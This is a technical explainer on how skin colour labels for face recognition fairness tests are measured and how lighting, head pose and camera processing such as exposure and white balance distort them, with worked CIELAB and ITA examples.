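# Measuring skin colour from face images: how light and cameras distort demographic labels

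## What a skin colour label is meant to record

Face recognition systems compare photographs of faces to determine whether they show the same person. Phones, banks, border gates and police forces use them, and researchers have tested for years whether the errors fall evenly on everyone, including people with different skin colours. To find out whether a system errs more often for people with darker skin, an evaluator needs photographs of known people and a label for each person's skin colour, either a number or a category. Often nobody measured skin colour when the pictures were taken, so the evaluator computes a colour from the pixels, which is called an image-based reading. Whether this reading is adequate depends on what the label should record, and researchers have given more than one answer.

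### How a test counts errors

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, which is higher when the two faces are more alike. The operator sets a threshold, and a pair that scores above it counts as a match. An evaluator tests the system on mated pairs (two images of the same person) and non-mated pairs (images of two different people). The false non-match rate is the share of mated pairs that the system wrongly rejects, and the false match rate is the share of non-mated pairs that it wrongly accepts.

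Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the evaluator has 1,000 mated pairs from lighter-skinned people and 1,000 from darker-skinned people. If 20 pairs in the lighter group and 50 in the darker group score below it, the false non-match rates are 2% and 5%. Suppose each group also supplies 100,000 non-mated pairs, and 10 in the lighter group and 30 in the darker group score above 0.60. The false match rates are then 0.01% and 0.03%. The international standard for such comparisons, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), allows an evaluator to express a gap as a difference or as a ratio. Here the gap in false match rates is only 0.02 percentage points as a difference, but a factor of three as a ratio. A higher threshold would reduce false matches in both groups and increase false non-matches. All four rates depend on the skin colour labels, which determine the group each pair is counted in.

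### Why skin colour and not race

Earlier tests mostly sorted people by race. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial software that guesses gender from face photographs, gives two reasons to label images by skin colour instead. People within one racial category can look very different, so a benchmark of lighter-skinned Black faces would reveal little about how well the software works on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time within a country.

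Another problem is that datasets get their race labels in different ways. *Revisiting the Fitzpatrick Scale and Face Photo-based Estimates of Skin Phenotypes* (Howard, Sirotin and Tipton, 2020) contrasts one collection in which software assigned race with another that took it from mugshot records. Privacy law also protects data on race, and many image collections have no race labels. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) gives this as a reason fairness researchers turned to skin tone as a substitute.

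Skin colour varies within populations. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018), a review from L'Oréal's research arm, reports instrument readings that range from light to dark in India and Thailand, and from light to brown among Hispanic people in Brazil, Mexico and the United States.

In the same readings, skin in Japan and China was light or intermediate, as was much of the White skin measured in France, Russia and the United States, so a skin colour label does not reliably distinguish these groups. A system trained on too few East Asian faces might confuse them with one another, and its errors could then differ widely by ancestry but hardly at all by skin colour. The label also omits face shape and everything social about race; the ISO standard lists skin lightness among biological characteristics and ethnicity among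 social constructs. Skin colour is a good variable for testing whether errors rise as skin gets darker, but it is a poor stand-in for race. A test that finds no gap by skin colour does not rule out a gap by race.

### What gives skin its colour

Skin reflects some of the light that falls on it, absorbs some, and scatters the rest internally before part of it comes back out. Most of the colour comes from melanin, a pigment in the epidermis, the outer layer, which occurs as brown-black eumelanin and yellow-red pheomelanin. According to Del Bino and colleagues, people of different ancestry have about the same density of pigment-making cells but differ in the amount and type of melanin those cells make and in how its granules are arranged in the tissue. Beneath the epidermis is the dermis, where haemoglobin in the blood absorbs green and yellow light but very little red, so more blood near the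 surface makes skin redder. Fibres in the dermis scatter light back towards the surface.

Skin reflectance is the share of incoming light that the skin reflects at each wavelength. It is a property of the skin, so it stays the same whether the person stands in sunshine or under a street lamp. The light that reaches a camera depends on both the skin's reflectance and the light source, so it varies with the lighting.

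A skin colour label might refer to any of three things. Dermatologists often want the reflectance of untanned skin, which they call constitutive pigmentation, and they measure it where the sun seldom reaches. *Results of longitudinal Nutri-D study*, for example, measured it on the inside of the upper arm and measured sun-altered colour on the outer arm.

A second candidate is the current colour of the face, including any tan and make-up. Face recognition cameras capture this colour, not that of the inside of the arm. Researchers can measure it with a colorimeter, a calibrated device that touches the skin, lights it with its own lamp and reports its colour. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) used the DSM III Colormeter, which images a patch of 7 square millimetres under two white light-emitting diodes.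 They placed it on each cheekbone without cleaning the skin first, so their readings include make-up as well as tan, as a photograph does.

Apparent colour is the colour of the face in one particular picture, including the effects of the light and the camera. A person has one current colour on a given day, but a separate apparent colour in each photograph.

Thong and colleagues deliberately choose to measure apparent colour. They reason that it is the right variable for finding bias in software because software receives only pixels, and that constitutive colour matters more to dermatology and cosmetics. The ISO standard instead treats a demographic group as a property of the person, not of the image, and advises against inferring the group from the same image used to test the system. It gives the example of a distorting lens. If the evaluator measures the width of a face in a distorted picture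 and sorts people by it, the distortion affects both the grouping and the recognition score, so the two will appear related.

Both positions are reasonable, for different questions. Apparent colour is suitable for testing whether a system fails on faces that look dark in the picture. The question at the start was whether it fails more often for people with darker skin. Apparent colour alone is not enough to answer it, because the same person may be labelled lighter in one photograph and darker in the next. To answer it, the label should record reflectance, which in practice means the current colour of the face.

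### Putting a colour into numbers

Image files usually store colour as red, green and blue values in an encoding called sRGB. Researchers convert these to CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976 to follow human vision more closely. Its L* coordinate is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* coordinate runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b* coordinate from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Skin has positive a* and b* values.

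The distance between two colours in this space is the colour difference:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

A ΔE of about 2 is barely visible. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports an average ΔE of 3.5 between colorimeter readings from the two sides of each volunteer's face.

Hue angle places a skin colour between red and yellow:

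Hue angle = arctan(b* / a*), in degrees

A low angle means redder skin, a high one yellower. The most widely used single number for skin, however, is the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

A larger angle means lighter skin. Dermatologists divide the angle into six classes. The last column below gives the lightness range of each class when b* is 18.

| Class | ITA | L* if b* is 18 |
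|---|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° | above 75.7 |
| Light | 41° to 55° | 65.6 to 75.7 |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° | 59.6 to 65.6 |
| Tan | 10° to 28° | 53.2 to 59.6 |
| Brown | −30° to 10° | 39.6 to 53.2 |
| Dark | below −30° | below 39.6 |

A face with L* = 62, a* = 12 and b* = 18 has an ITA of arctan((62 − 50)/18), or 33.7°, which is classed as intermediate. Its hue angle is arctan(18/12), or 56.3°. If a second reading of the same face gives L* = 59 with a* and b* unchanged, the ITA drops to arctan((59 − 50)/18), or 26.6°, which is classed as tan. The two readings differ by 3 units of ΔE, less than the average difference between the two sides of one face.

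Because b* is in the denominator of the ITA formula, a yellower reading moves the angle towards zero. Raising b* from 18 to 24 in the first reading above lowers the ITA from 33.7° to 26.6°, so the person seems darker. The same change for a face with L* = 38 raises the ITA from −33.7° to −26.6°, which moves the person from dark to brown. A yellow tint from a lamp or camera setting therefore makes light skin seem darker and dark skin seem lighter.

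ITA summarises pigment well when calculated from instrument readings. Del Bino and colleagues cite skin samples in which it accounted for 87% of the variance in epidermal melanin content. However, it omits a*, so two people with the same L* and b* get the same ITA even if one has redder skin. Thong and colleagues note that ITA's inventors, who were describing how White skin tans, acknowledged this omission as a limitation for other populations. Cook and colleagues add that the fixed reference lightness of 50 has no theoretical support. Both groups instead use separate numbers for lightness and hue. L* alone is also unaffected by errors in b*.

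### Fitzpatrick, Monk and colorimetric scales

Many evaluators use a scale with a few steps instead of a continuous number. The oldest in common use, the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), was designed to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not to record its colour. In the 1970s, doctors treated psoriasis with a drug, methoxsalen, followed by ultraviolet light, and used hair and eye colour to judge how much a patient could tolerate. Thomas Fitzpatrick, the Harvard dermatologist who devised the scale, recalled that several dark-haired white patients had severe reactions to doses that were too high (Fitzpatrick, 1988). He began asking people how their skin burned and tanned instead. The 1975 version had four types, all for white skin. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, were added later and are based more on pigmentation or ethnic origin than on answers about sunburn.

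FST came into computer vision in 2018 through *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Three annotators gave each portrait one of the six types, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive label. The paper grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker". The three commercial products tested misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The finding became famous, and later studies of face recognition and of pedestrian detection for self-driving cars adopted the labelling method.

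Howard and colleagues argue that an FST guessed from a photograph is not an FST at all. The real one comes from a person's own answers about burning and tanning, or from a doctor who examines the person, and a portrait supplies neither. Change the questions or the categories of such a scale and you have a different scale. What the annotators recorded was a six-step judgement of how dark a face looked in a picture. (Even a proper self-reported FST tracks measured lightness only weakly.)

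The objection is more serious for later uses of the method than for *Gender Shades* itself. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries at opposite ends of the skin colour range, used portraits with steady lighting, and compared only two broad groups, so they probably put few people in the wrong group. Someone who assigns all six types to snapshots from the web has none of these safeguards.

The Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale is a palette of ten colours that the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk chose to cover the range of human skin better than FST does. Google released it for anyone to use. A rater picks the colour closest to the person's skin. The scale has become common in biometric testing. The laboratory iBeta uses it to label people in tests under the ISO standard, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias*. Cook and colleagues point out that how Monk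 arrived at the ten colours is not public.

The Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale is a ten-step palette based on 2,517 colorimeter readings of faces. Its steps are evenly spaced in lightness from L* = 70 down to L* = 20, and the typical hue and strength of colour at each step were estimated from the readings. Steps 7 to 10 all fall into the individual typology angle (ITA) class "dark", while no step falls into "light". An evaluator who sorts people by the six ITA classes therefore groups together darker-skinned people whom the CST scale would spread over four steps.

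## How light and head pose change the colour of the same face

Whichever scale an evaluator chooses, measuring skin colour from an image relies on pixel values, which depend only partly on the skin's reflectance. They also depend on the light source, the direction the skin faces and the objects around it, all of which can change between two photographs of the same person taken on the same day.

### What one pixel records

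A camera sensor has separate red, green and blue channels. Each channel adds up the light it receives over all visible wavelengths:

V = S × Σ E(λ) × R(λ) × Q(λ)

V is the recorded value, E(λ) is the strength of the light source at wavelength λ, R(λ) is the reflectance of the skin, Q(λ) is the sensitivity of the channel, and Σ is the sum over wavelengths. S is a shading factor, which is 1 when the skin squarely faces the source and 0 when none of the source's light reaches it. V is linear, so twice the light gives twice the value. The sRGB encoding compresses these values, and software has to undo the compression before the arithmetic below holds.

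The evaluator wants the skin's reflectance R but has only the pixel value V. If one person's skin reflects half as much of the light as another's at every wavelength, but the light on that person is twice as strong, their pixels are identical. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* that multiplying the light by any factor s and dividing the reflectance by s leaves the image unchanged. Infinitely many combinations of light and skin can therefore produce the same photograph.

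Using more pixels from the same face helps only a little. Differences between the pixels can reveal where the light comes from, but not its overall strength, which affects them all. Colour offers a weak clue to whether the skin is dark or the light is dim. Melanin absorbs blue light more strongly than red, so darker skin does not reflect all colours less by the same proportion. But the colour of the lamp also changes the balance of red and blue. Feng and colleagues find better evidence in the rest of the scene, which shares the same light but is removed by a tight crop.

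Software that estimates lighting from faces can attribute part of the skin's own darkness or lightness to the light. *Learning Illumination from Diverse Portraits* (2020) describes a neural network that estimates the light around a person from a portrait. On average, it underestimated the light by about 20% for test subjects with very dark skin and overestimated it by about as much for those with very light skin. In the same study, the forehead of the lightest-skinned test subject reflected almost 3.5 times as much light as that of the darkest, a small difference compared with the range of everyday lighting.

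### Half the light, twice the light

Skin that squarely faces a neutral white lamp might give linear red, green and blue values of (0.30, 0.18, 0.12). CIELAB lightness depends on a weighted sum of the three, Y = 0.2126 × 0.30 + 0.7152 × 0.18 + 0.0722 × 0.12, which is 0.201. Lightness is then 116 × ∛Y − 16, or about 52. The same conversion gives an a* of 9 and a b* of 16, so the ITA is arctan((52 − 50)/16), or 7°, which is in the class "brown". The table shows the results for the same skin under other amounts of light.

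| Light on the skin | L* | a* | b* | ITA | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 27 | 6 | 10 | −67° | dark |
| Half | 38 | 7 | 13 | −44° | dark |
| Full | 52 | 9 | 16 | 7° | brown |
| Double | 70 | 12 | 20 | 44° | light |

The person's skin is the same in every row. With 4% more light than in the "full" row, the reading changes from brown to tan, and over a threefold range of light it spans five of the six ITA classes. The ITA is most sensitive around L* = 50, where it changes sign. Going from half to full light changes it by 51°, compared with 23° from a quarter to half.

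Changes of this size are easy to produce. Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a person 1.4 metres from a bare bulb receives half as much light as a person 1 metre away. A camera's automatic exposure compensates for some of this, but it responds to the brightness of the picture and doesn't measure the skin.

The hue angle is 60° in every row because changing the light multiplies a* and b* by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. *Geometry-Driven Shadow Harmonisation for Composited Faces* (KP, 2026), which describes a method for adding realistic shadows to pasted-in faces, proves the underlying result that darkening all three channels by one factor leaves the ratios of red to green to blue unchanged in linear values. In sRGB-encoded values, the ratios hold only approximately.

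### The angle of the skin and the shadows on it

Skin that tilts away from a lamp receives less light because the same beam spreads over a larger area. The shading factor follows the cosine law:

S = cos θ

θ is the angle between the direction of the lamp and the line that points straight out from the skin. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so a cheek at that angle to the only lamp gets half the light. In the example above its ITA falls from 7° to −44°, and the reading passes from brown to dark at an angle of about 51°. At 73° the cheek has lost a factor of 3.5, as much as separated the lightest and darkest foreheads in the portrait study.

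Removing this effect properly requires knowing where every lamp is and how the face is shaped. Weyrich, Matusik and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Human Faces using a Measurement-Based Skin Reflectance Model*, did so for 149 people. Each person sat with closed eyes in a dome of 16 cameras and 150 lamps, which fired one after another in about 25 seconds, while a separate scanner recorded the shape of the face. For each point on the skin, the researchers then divided the light that came back by the light that had arrived, with the cosine included. An ordinary photograph does not provide the lamp positions or the exact shape of the face.

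The cosine law darkens skin slightly too sharply, because light that enters at one point travels sideways beneath the surface and comes out at another. Weyrich and colleagues' measurements on the cheek imply average travel distances of about 1.8 mm for red light and 0.6 mm for blue, so the edges of shadows on skin are soft and a little reddish. KP uses a softened cosine that, like the plain law, gives 50% at 60°. At 90°, where the plain law gives zero, the softened version gives 12%, and it reaches zero at 106°. KP chose these settings to look right and did not fit them to measurements, but they suggest that the plain law is adequate up to about 60°.

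Skin that faces the lamp can also be in shadow. When light comes from one side, the nose blocks it from part of the opposite cheek. KP's method has to trace a line from each point of the face to the lamp to find these shadows, because the angle between the skin and the light is not enough to identify them. Eye sockets, the creases beside the nostrils and the line between the lips are darker because the surrounding face blocks some of the stray light from the room.

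### Shine, clothing and mixed light

Some of the light never enters the skin. It bounces off the thin film of oil on the surface and so carries the colour of the lamp, unaffected by the pigment underneath. Bahmani, Plesh and colleagues (2021), in *SREDS*, a proposed skin colour measure, build on a standard model that adds this surface reflection as a second term:

V = S × Σ E(λ) × R(λ) × Q(λ) + H × Σ E(λ) × Q(λ)

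H is the strength of the shine, which depends on the angles between lamp, skin and camera. The skin's reflectance R does not appear in the second term. Bahmani and colleagues compared photographs of one person with the lamp at angles from −45° to 45°, in steps of 15°. The shine on the forehead changed with the angle, while the underlying skin colour stayed stable. Weyrich and colleagues found that shine also varies between regions of the face.

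If a white lamp adds 0.10 of shine to each channel in the worked example, the pixel becomes (0.40, 0.28, 0.22). Its L* rises to 62 and its b* falls to 12, since white light dilutes the yellow. Both changes raise the ITA, to about 45°, so the brown skin is now classified as light. Extra light that raised L* to 62 without adding shine would give an ITA of only 33°. The same amount of shine makes up a larger share of the pixel on darker skin.

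Nearby surfaces also reflect light onto the face. A white shirt brightens the jaw and the underside of the chin, and a coloured one tints them. Suppose a red shirt adds 20% more red light and 2% more green and blue light at the jaw. The pixel in the example becomes (0.36, 0.184, 0.122), the ITA rises from 7° to 12°, which is classed as tan, and the hue angle falls from 60° to 52°. The hue angle is therefore stable only while the colour of the light stays the same.

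Mixed lighting can put the two halves of a face in different skin colour categories. Suppose a person with lighter skin, with linear RGB values of (0.60, 0.36, 0.24) and an ITA of 44°, has daylight on one cheek and lamplight on the other, and the lamp gives 30% more red and 40% less blue than daylight. The daylit cheek still has an ITA of 44° and is classed as light. The lamplit cheek has a similar L* of 72, but its b* rises to 39 and its ITA drops to 29°, which is classed as intermediate. White balance, the camera's correction for the colour of the light, usually applies one setting to the whole picture, so it cannot correct both cheeks.

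### When the head turns

Turning the head changes the angle of each part of the face and often the light that falls on it. The simplest case is a single lamp straight ahead, with no light from walls or ceiling. In this example, the forehead points directly forwards and each cheek points 40° outwards. The table gives the ITA of each area before and after the person turns their head by 30°, using the skin from the first example.

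| Area | Angle to lamp, facing forwards | ITA | Angle to lamp, head turned | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 0° | 7° | 30° | −5° |
| Cheek that turns towards the lamp | 40° | −15° | 10° | 6° |
| Cheek that turns away | 40° | −15° | 70° | −59° |

All three areas are in the brown class before the head turns. Afterwards, the far cheek is well into the dark class, so an evaluator who samples that cheek labels the face differently from one who samples the forehead. Ceiling lamps have the same effect when the head tilts. Looking down puts the chin and jaw further into shade, and looking up brings them back into the light. In a real room, light reflected from the walls brightens the shadows, so these figures are close to the worst case.

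The light on a face can vary even when the lamps stay in place. *Hallucinating optimal high-dimensional subspaces* (2014) tests face matching on the Cambridge Face Motion Database, in which people sat or stood before the same arrangement of lamps. Their faces still looked markedly different in brightness and shadow, because they differed in height and chose their own position in front of the camera.

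### How large the changes are in measured faces

The broadest controlled test comes from Bahmani and colleagues, who used Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection of face photographs. They computed ITA from the forehead and cheeks in about 150,000 images of 314 people, taken from three viewpoints under 19 lightings. After rescaling the readings to a standard deviation of 1, they measured the spread of each person's readings. The average spread was 0.40 in high-resolution frontal photographs and 0.93 across the viewpoints and lightings. At 0.93, one person's readings vary almost as much as everyone's combined, and differences between people account for roughly a seventh of the variance.

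The laboratory varied the light deliberately, and the figure does not separate the effect of light from that of viewpoint. In two collections with uncontrolled light the spread was smaller, at 0.45 for a set of police mugshots and 0.65 for a collection of 13,152 people. The photographs in the larger set were taken 164 days apart on average, so tanning may explain some of its spread.

Pose alone, in steadier light, has a much smaller effect. Kang and Kim, in *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology*, analysed pictures of 965 Korean people taken with one camera from seven angles: front, tilted up and down, and 15° and 30° to each side. The average colour difference between two angles was about 2.1, by a revised version of the ΔE formula, and it exceeded 2 for the wider turns. The chin varied most and the forehead least. Agreement between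 angles ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

These figures are reassuring only for similar rooms, and the dataset's providers did not disclose the lamps. If the camera moved around a still head, the angle between skin and lamp never changed, so the test missed the effect of the cosine law. The group's average front-view colour has an ITA of 27°, one degree below the line between tan and intermediate, so two more units of lightness would move it from tan to intermediate.

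Two other tests change the light on a face by computer. Thong and colleagues measured skin colour in images of one person that a neural network had relit from different directions and at different strengths. L* changed by up to 6 points, while the hue angle stayed stable, as expected from the arithmetic above for light of constant colour. Six points is a mild change, equivalent to about a quarter less light for skin with an L* of 52.

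In *True to Tone?* (2026), Schneider, Menezes and colleagues extracted skin colours from 827 studio portraits in four ways. They applied each colour to the same digital head and rendered it under three lightings: a frontal lamp, a studio arrangement called Paramount, and light estimated from the original photograph. Across 19,848 renderings, the colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. The extraction method and the way the software renders skin also affect these errors, so the results do not isolate the effect of light.

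Matching photographs of real people to a fixed palette also produces errors. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) released 1,515 images of 19 people in varied poses and lighting. Each person's pictures were taken within four hours, so their skin had no time to tan or fade. The researchers averaged the skin pixels in each image and picked the nearest of the ten Monk Skin Tone colours. The results did not match the labels that Ellis Monk had approved for these people, even when they cropped a patch of bare skin by hand.

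## How the camera changes the colour it records

Two photographs of the same face, taken under the same lamp and from the same angle, can show different skin colours if the cameras or their settings differ. Before saving a picture, a camera filters the light into three colours, sets an exposure, rescales the colours to allow for the lamp, converts them to sRGB, adjusts the brightness, smooths out noise and compresses the result. Someone who knows the settings can reverse some of these steps, but an evaluator usually has only the JPEG file, which doesn't record all the settings.

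### Colour filters and sensors

The cells of a camera sensor cannot distinguish wavelengths, so manufacturers cover each cell with a red, green or blue filter. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each cell from its neighbours. The estimates can tint fine edges such as eyelashes, but they hardly change the average colour of a cheek.

The filters matter more. They largely determine Q(λ), the sensitivity in the pixel equation. *Cross-Camera Convolutional Color Constancy* (2020) notes that this sensitivity often differs markedly between camera models. Suppose one person's skin reflects 20% of the light at 520 nanometres and 16% at 560, where blood absorbs strongly. A second person has more melanin but less blood near the surface, and reflects 17% at 520 and 19% at 560. If camera A's green channel weights the two wavelengths equally, it records 0.18 for both people. If camera B's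 green channel gives 30% of the weight to 520 and 70% to 560, it records 0.172 for the first person and 0.184 for the second, a difference of 7%.

Neither camera is faulty, and the light is the same. Camera A's green channel recorded no difference, so no later processing can recover one from its file. In practice, other differences add to this one. For example, Kang and Kim got average L* values of 53, 61 and 65 for the same 965 people from a tablet, a phone and a studio camera, respectively, although the rooms also differed.

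### Exposure set from the whole scene

Exposure determines how much light the camera records. A simple automatic system measures the average brightness of the whole frame and scales it to a middle grey, about 18% of the maximum. This works if the scene reflects about 18% of the light falling on it on average, but a white wall reflects far more, so the camera cuts the exposure and darkens everything in front of the wall.

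In the example below, a darker or a lighter face fills 20% of the frame and a wall fills the rest. The darker face reflects 8% of the light, an L* of 34, and the lighter one reflects 35%, an L* of 66.

| Face | Wall | Recorded value of the face | L* in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker (L* 34) | Grey, reflects 18% | 0.090 | 36 |
| Darker (L* 34) | White, reflects 80% | 0.022 | 16 |
| Lighter (L* 66) | Grey, reflects 18% | 0.294 | 61 |
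| Lighter (L* 66) | White, reflects 80% | 0.089 | 36 |

The lighter person in front of the white wall has the same recorded L* as the darker person in front of the grey wall. The white wall makes the camera record both faces as darker, by a factor of 3.3 for the lighter face and 4.1 for the darker one. The darker face falls to 2% of the camera's range, where random noise makes up a larger share of the signal.

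Too much exposure, the opposite error, destroys information because a channel that has reached its maximum cannot record any more light. In skin, the red channel reaches its maximum first. Doubling the exposure of the lighter skin from the mixed-lighting example, with linear values of (0.60, 0.36, 0.24), should give (1.20, 0.72, 0.48), but the camera records (1.00, 0.72, 0.48). The hue angle rises from 60° to 73°, so the skin appears yellower. The hue angle does not change with the amount of light only as long as no channel is at its maximum.

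### Exposure set from the face

Many phones and webcams now detect a face and set the exposure from it, brightening the picture for darker skin and darkening it for lighter skin. This makes faces easier to see but shrinks the recorded differences between people. If a camera scaled every face to middle grey, the two people in the table would both have an L* of about 50, and lightness measured from the image could not distinguish them. Real cameras make only part of this adjustment, and the amount varies by model.

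In *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face-Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones*, Borek, Schwartz and Spooner (2024) of Imatest, which makes camera-testing equipment, used three webcams to film a dark-skinned and a light-skinned mannequin under identical light. They placed a ColorChecker, a card of 24 patches with known colours, beside each head. The webcam without face detection severely underexposed the dark mannequin. The two with face detection exposed its face properly but overexposed its surroundings. On one of these, the card's average colour error, by the revised ΔE formula, was 20 beside the dark mannequin and 3.5 beside the light one.

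Borek (2025), in *Improving Image Equity*, reports a similar comparison with one consumer webcam. The card's average error was 18.4 with the dark mannequin, 9.2 with no mannequin and 5.9 with the light one. The card and the lamps did not change, so the differences came from the camera's response to the mannequin.

The 2024 study also tested the three webcams and three phones on ten printed faces based on the Monk Skin Tone scale. For darker faces, errors in the lightness of the face and the colours of the card were larger and varied more between devices. However, Borek later found that faces printed to match the Monk colours were lighter and more yellow-green than real skin. Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026), in *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data*, then photographed ten people under 12 lightings and compared them with improved prints of the same people. The prints matched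 light and medium skin well, but in the camera's JPEG files they matched the three darkest skin tones less closely. The results for the darkest printed faces are therefore rough estimates of how cameras record real faces.

An evaluator cannot correct for exposure from the face alone. Many files list the aperture, shutter time and gain, so the evaluator can calculate how much light the camera let in, but not how bright the lamp was. Keeping only photographs that score high for image quality may still leave many with the wrong skin colour. For *A Skin Tone Annotated Face Image Dataset for Studying Demographic Variability*, Busch, Kibler and colleagues (2026) photographed 80 people with two cameras, at five exposures from a quarter to four times the normal level. Standard software for rating face image quality still gave high scores to the over- and underexposed pictures, because the features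 of the face remained visible.

### White balance and the average grey scene

Household bulbs give off more red and less blue light than daylight. White balance compensates by multiplying the red and blue channels by separate gains, so that a white object has equal red, green and blue values. The camera has to estimate the colour of the light from the picture, but the picture alone is not enough to determine it, because an orange cast could come from an orange lamp or from orange objects.

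A classic solution, the grey-world method, assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey. On that assumption, any excess red in the average comes from the lamp, so the camera reduces red until the red, green and blue averages are equal. The assumption fails when one colour covers a large area, as grass and sky do. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) points out that skin causes the same problem in portraits where the face fills much of the frame.

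Suppose the light is white, so the correct gains are 1. The face has the linear values (0.30, 0.18, 0.12), as in the earlier examples, and fills half the frame. The other half is a grey wall at (0.18, 0.18, 0.18), so the frame's average is (0.24, 0.18, 0.15). The grey-world method multiplies red by 0.18/0.24, or 0.75, and blue by 0.18/0.15, or 1.2, which changes the face to (0.225, 0.18, 0.144). Its a* falls from 9 to 3 and its b* from 16 to 8, so the skin loses about half its colour. If the face filled the whole frame, it would come out grey.

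The size of the error depends on the skin. A face lighter than the first but with the same balance of colours, (0.60, 0.36, 0.24), has more influence on the average and makes the blue gain 29% too high. For a face half as bright as the first, the gain is 12.5% too high. The method therefore distorts different people's colours by different amounts even when they stand in the same place under the same light.

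Few modern cameras rely on this method alone. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), they often combine it with other cues, such as a grey or white object in the scene or statistics learned from many photographs. Commercial systems often aim for colours that people prefer rather than neutral ones, as *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (2025) explains, so a photograph taken in warm evening light may keep some of its warmth. *Preferred Skin Color Reproduction Under Mixed Illumination* (2025) describes a white balance correction that adjusts the skin regions of a picture towards preferred skin colours. Such a correction could make a face look more attractive while making its recorded colour a less reliable guide to the person's actual skin colour.

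### What a 20% error in the blue gain does

An error in the blue gain mostly affects b*. The table shows how a 20% error affects the skin from the earlier examples (L* of 52) and lighter skin with the same balance of colours (L* of 65).

| L* with correct gain | Blue gain | b* | Hue angle | ITA | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 20% too low | 21 | 70° | 5° | brown |
| 52 | correct | 16 | 60° | 7° | brown |
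| 52 | 20% too high | 11 | 47° | 11° | tan |
| 65 | 20% too low | 25 | 70° | 30° | intermediate |
| 65 | correct | 19 | 60° | 38° | intermediate |
| 65 | 20% too high | 13 | 47° | 49° | light |

L* changes by less than 0.3 in every case, because blue contributes only 7% of the weighted sum from which L* is calculated. The hue angle shifts by 10° to 13°, regardless of skin lightness.

A white balance error changes the ITA less when L* is close to 50, because the numerator of the formula is then close to zero and the size of b* hardly matters. The ITA of the first skin in the table stays between 5° and 11°, and it passes from brown to tan only because it started 3° below the boundary. At an L* of 65 the numerator is 15, and the same error spreads the ITA over 19°, from near the bottom of the intermediate class to the middle of the light class. At an L* of 35 the shift goes the other way, from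 −51° to −43° with too little blue and to −61° with too much, but all three values are in the dark class, which has no lower limit. A white balance error is therefore more likely to relabel lighter people than the darkest.

Researchers at the University of Leeds and the phone maker Transsion tested several white-balance algorithms on one phone in *A New Method for Camera Auto White Balance for Portrait* (2025). They measured error as the angle between the corrected colour of a white patch and true neutral, so zero is perfect. A 20% error in the blue gain alone gives an angle of 5° to 6°. Under five lamps, from a very warm 2,300 kelvin to a daylight-like 6,500, a method that takes the brightest point in the scene as white was wrong by up to 9.8°, equivalent to a 33% to 42% error in the blue gain alone. An older method that uses skin colour as a clue was wrong by up to 8.9°. The researchers'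 own method, which starts from measured skin reflectance and the sensitivity of the phone's sensor, had an average error of 0.9° and a maximum of 1.6°.

They then photographed 14 people with dark skin under seven lamps. For most scenes below 6,500 kelvin, their method estimated the lamp's colour temperature to within 300 kelvin, but at 8,000 kelvin its largest error was 1,326 kelvin. The errors arose partly because the method used the average reflectance of dark skin for everyone, which also made very dark skin come out chocolate-coloured. The study gives no figures for colour error in the skin itself and included no light-skinned people, so its results don't show whether white balance errors are larger for one group than another. Low light generally makes these errors worse because cameras often misjudge the white balance gains, according to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement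 via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025).

An evaluator who knew the right gains could divide out a white balance error. Raw files, which hold the sensor values before most processing, usually record the gains the camera applied. But those gains reflect only the camera's estimate of the lamp's colour, and the error is in that estimate.

### The colour matrix

After white balance, the camera converts its own red, green and blue values to standard sRGB. Each output value is a weighted sum of the three inputs, and the nine weights form a 3 × 3 matrix. Engineers choose the weights by photographing a chart of known colours and minimising the average error. The matrix only approximately compensates for the sensor's sensitivities, because two differently coloured skins that produce identical sensor values will come out identical whatever the weights.

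The choice of chart affects how well the matrix works for skin. The ColorChecker has only two skin-coloured patches, one light and one dark, so a matrix fitted to it may be less accurate for the lightest, the darkest and many intermediate skin colours. Film photography had a similar problem, because from the 1950s photo laboratories adjusted their printing machines with Kodak's "Shirley card", which showed a light-skinned woman. A multiracial version did not appear until 1995.

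The matrix can also magnify an earlier mistake. Suppose the blue output is 1.5 times the sensor's blue minus 0.5 times its green. Sensor values of 0.14 for blue and 0.18 for green then give a blue output of 0.12. If the blue gain is 20% too high, the sensor's blue becomes 0.168 and the output becomes 0.162, which is 35% too high. The example in the table above applied the error directly to the sRGB values, so it may understate the effect inside a camera. In some cameras the white balance gains also select the matrix, so a wrong guess about the lamp also brings in the wrong weights. Anyone who has the matrix can reverse its effect, unless the camera clipped a value that fell outside the sRGB range.

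### Tone curves and brightened faces

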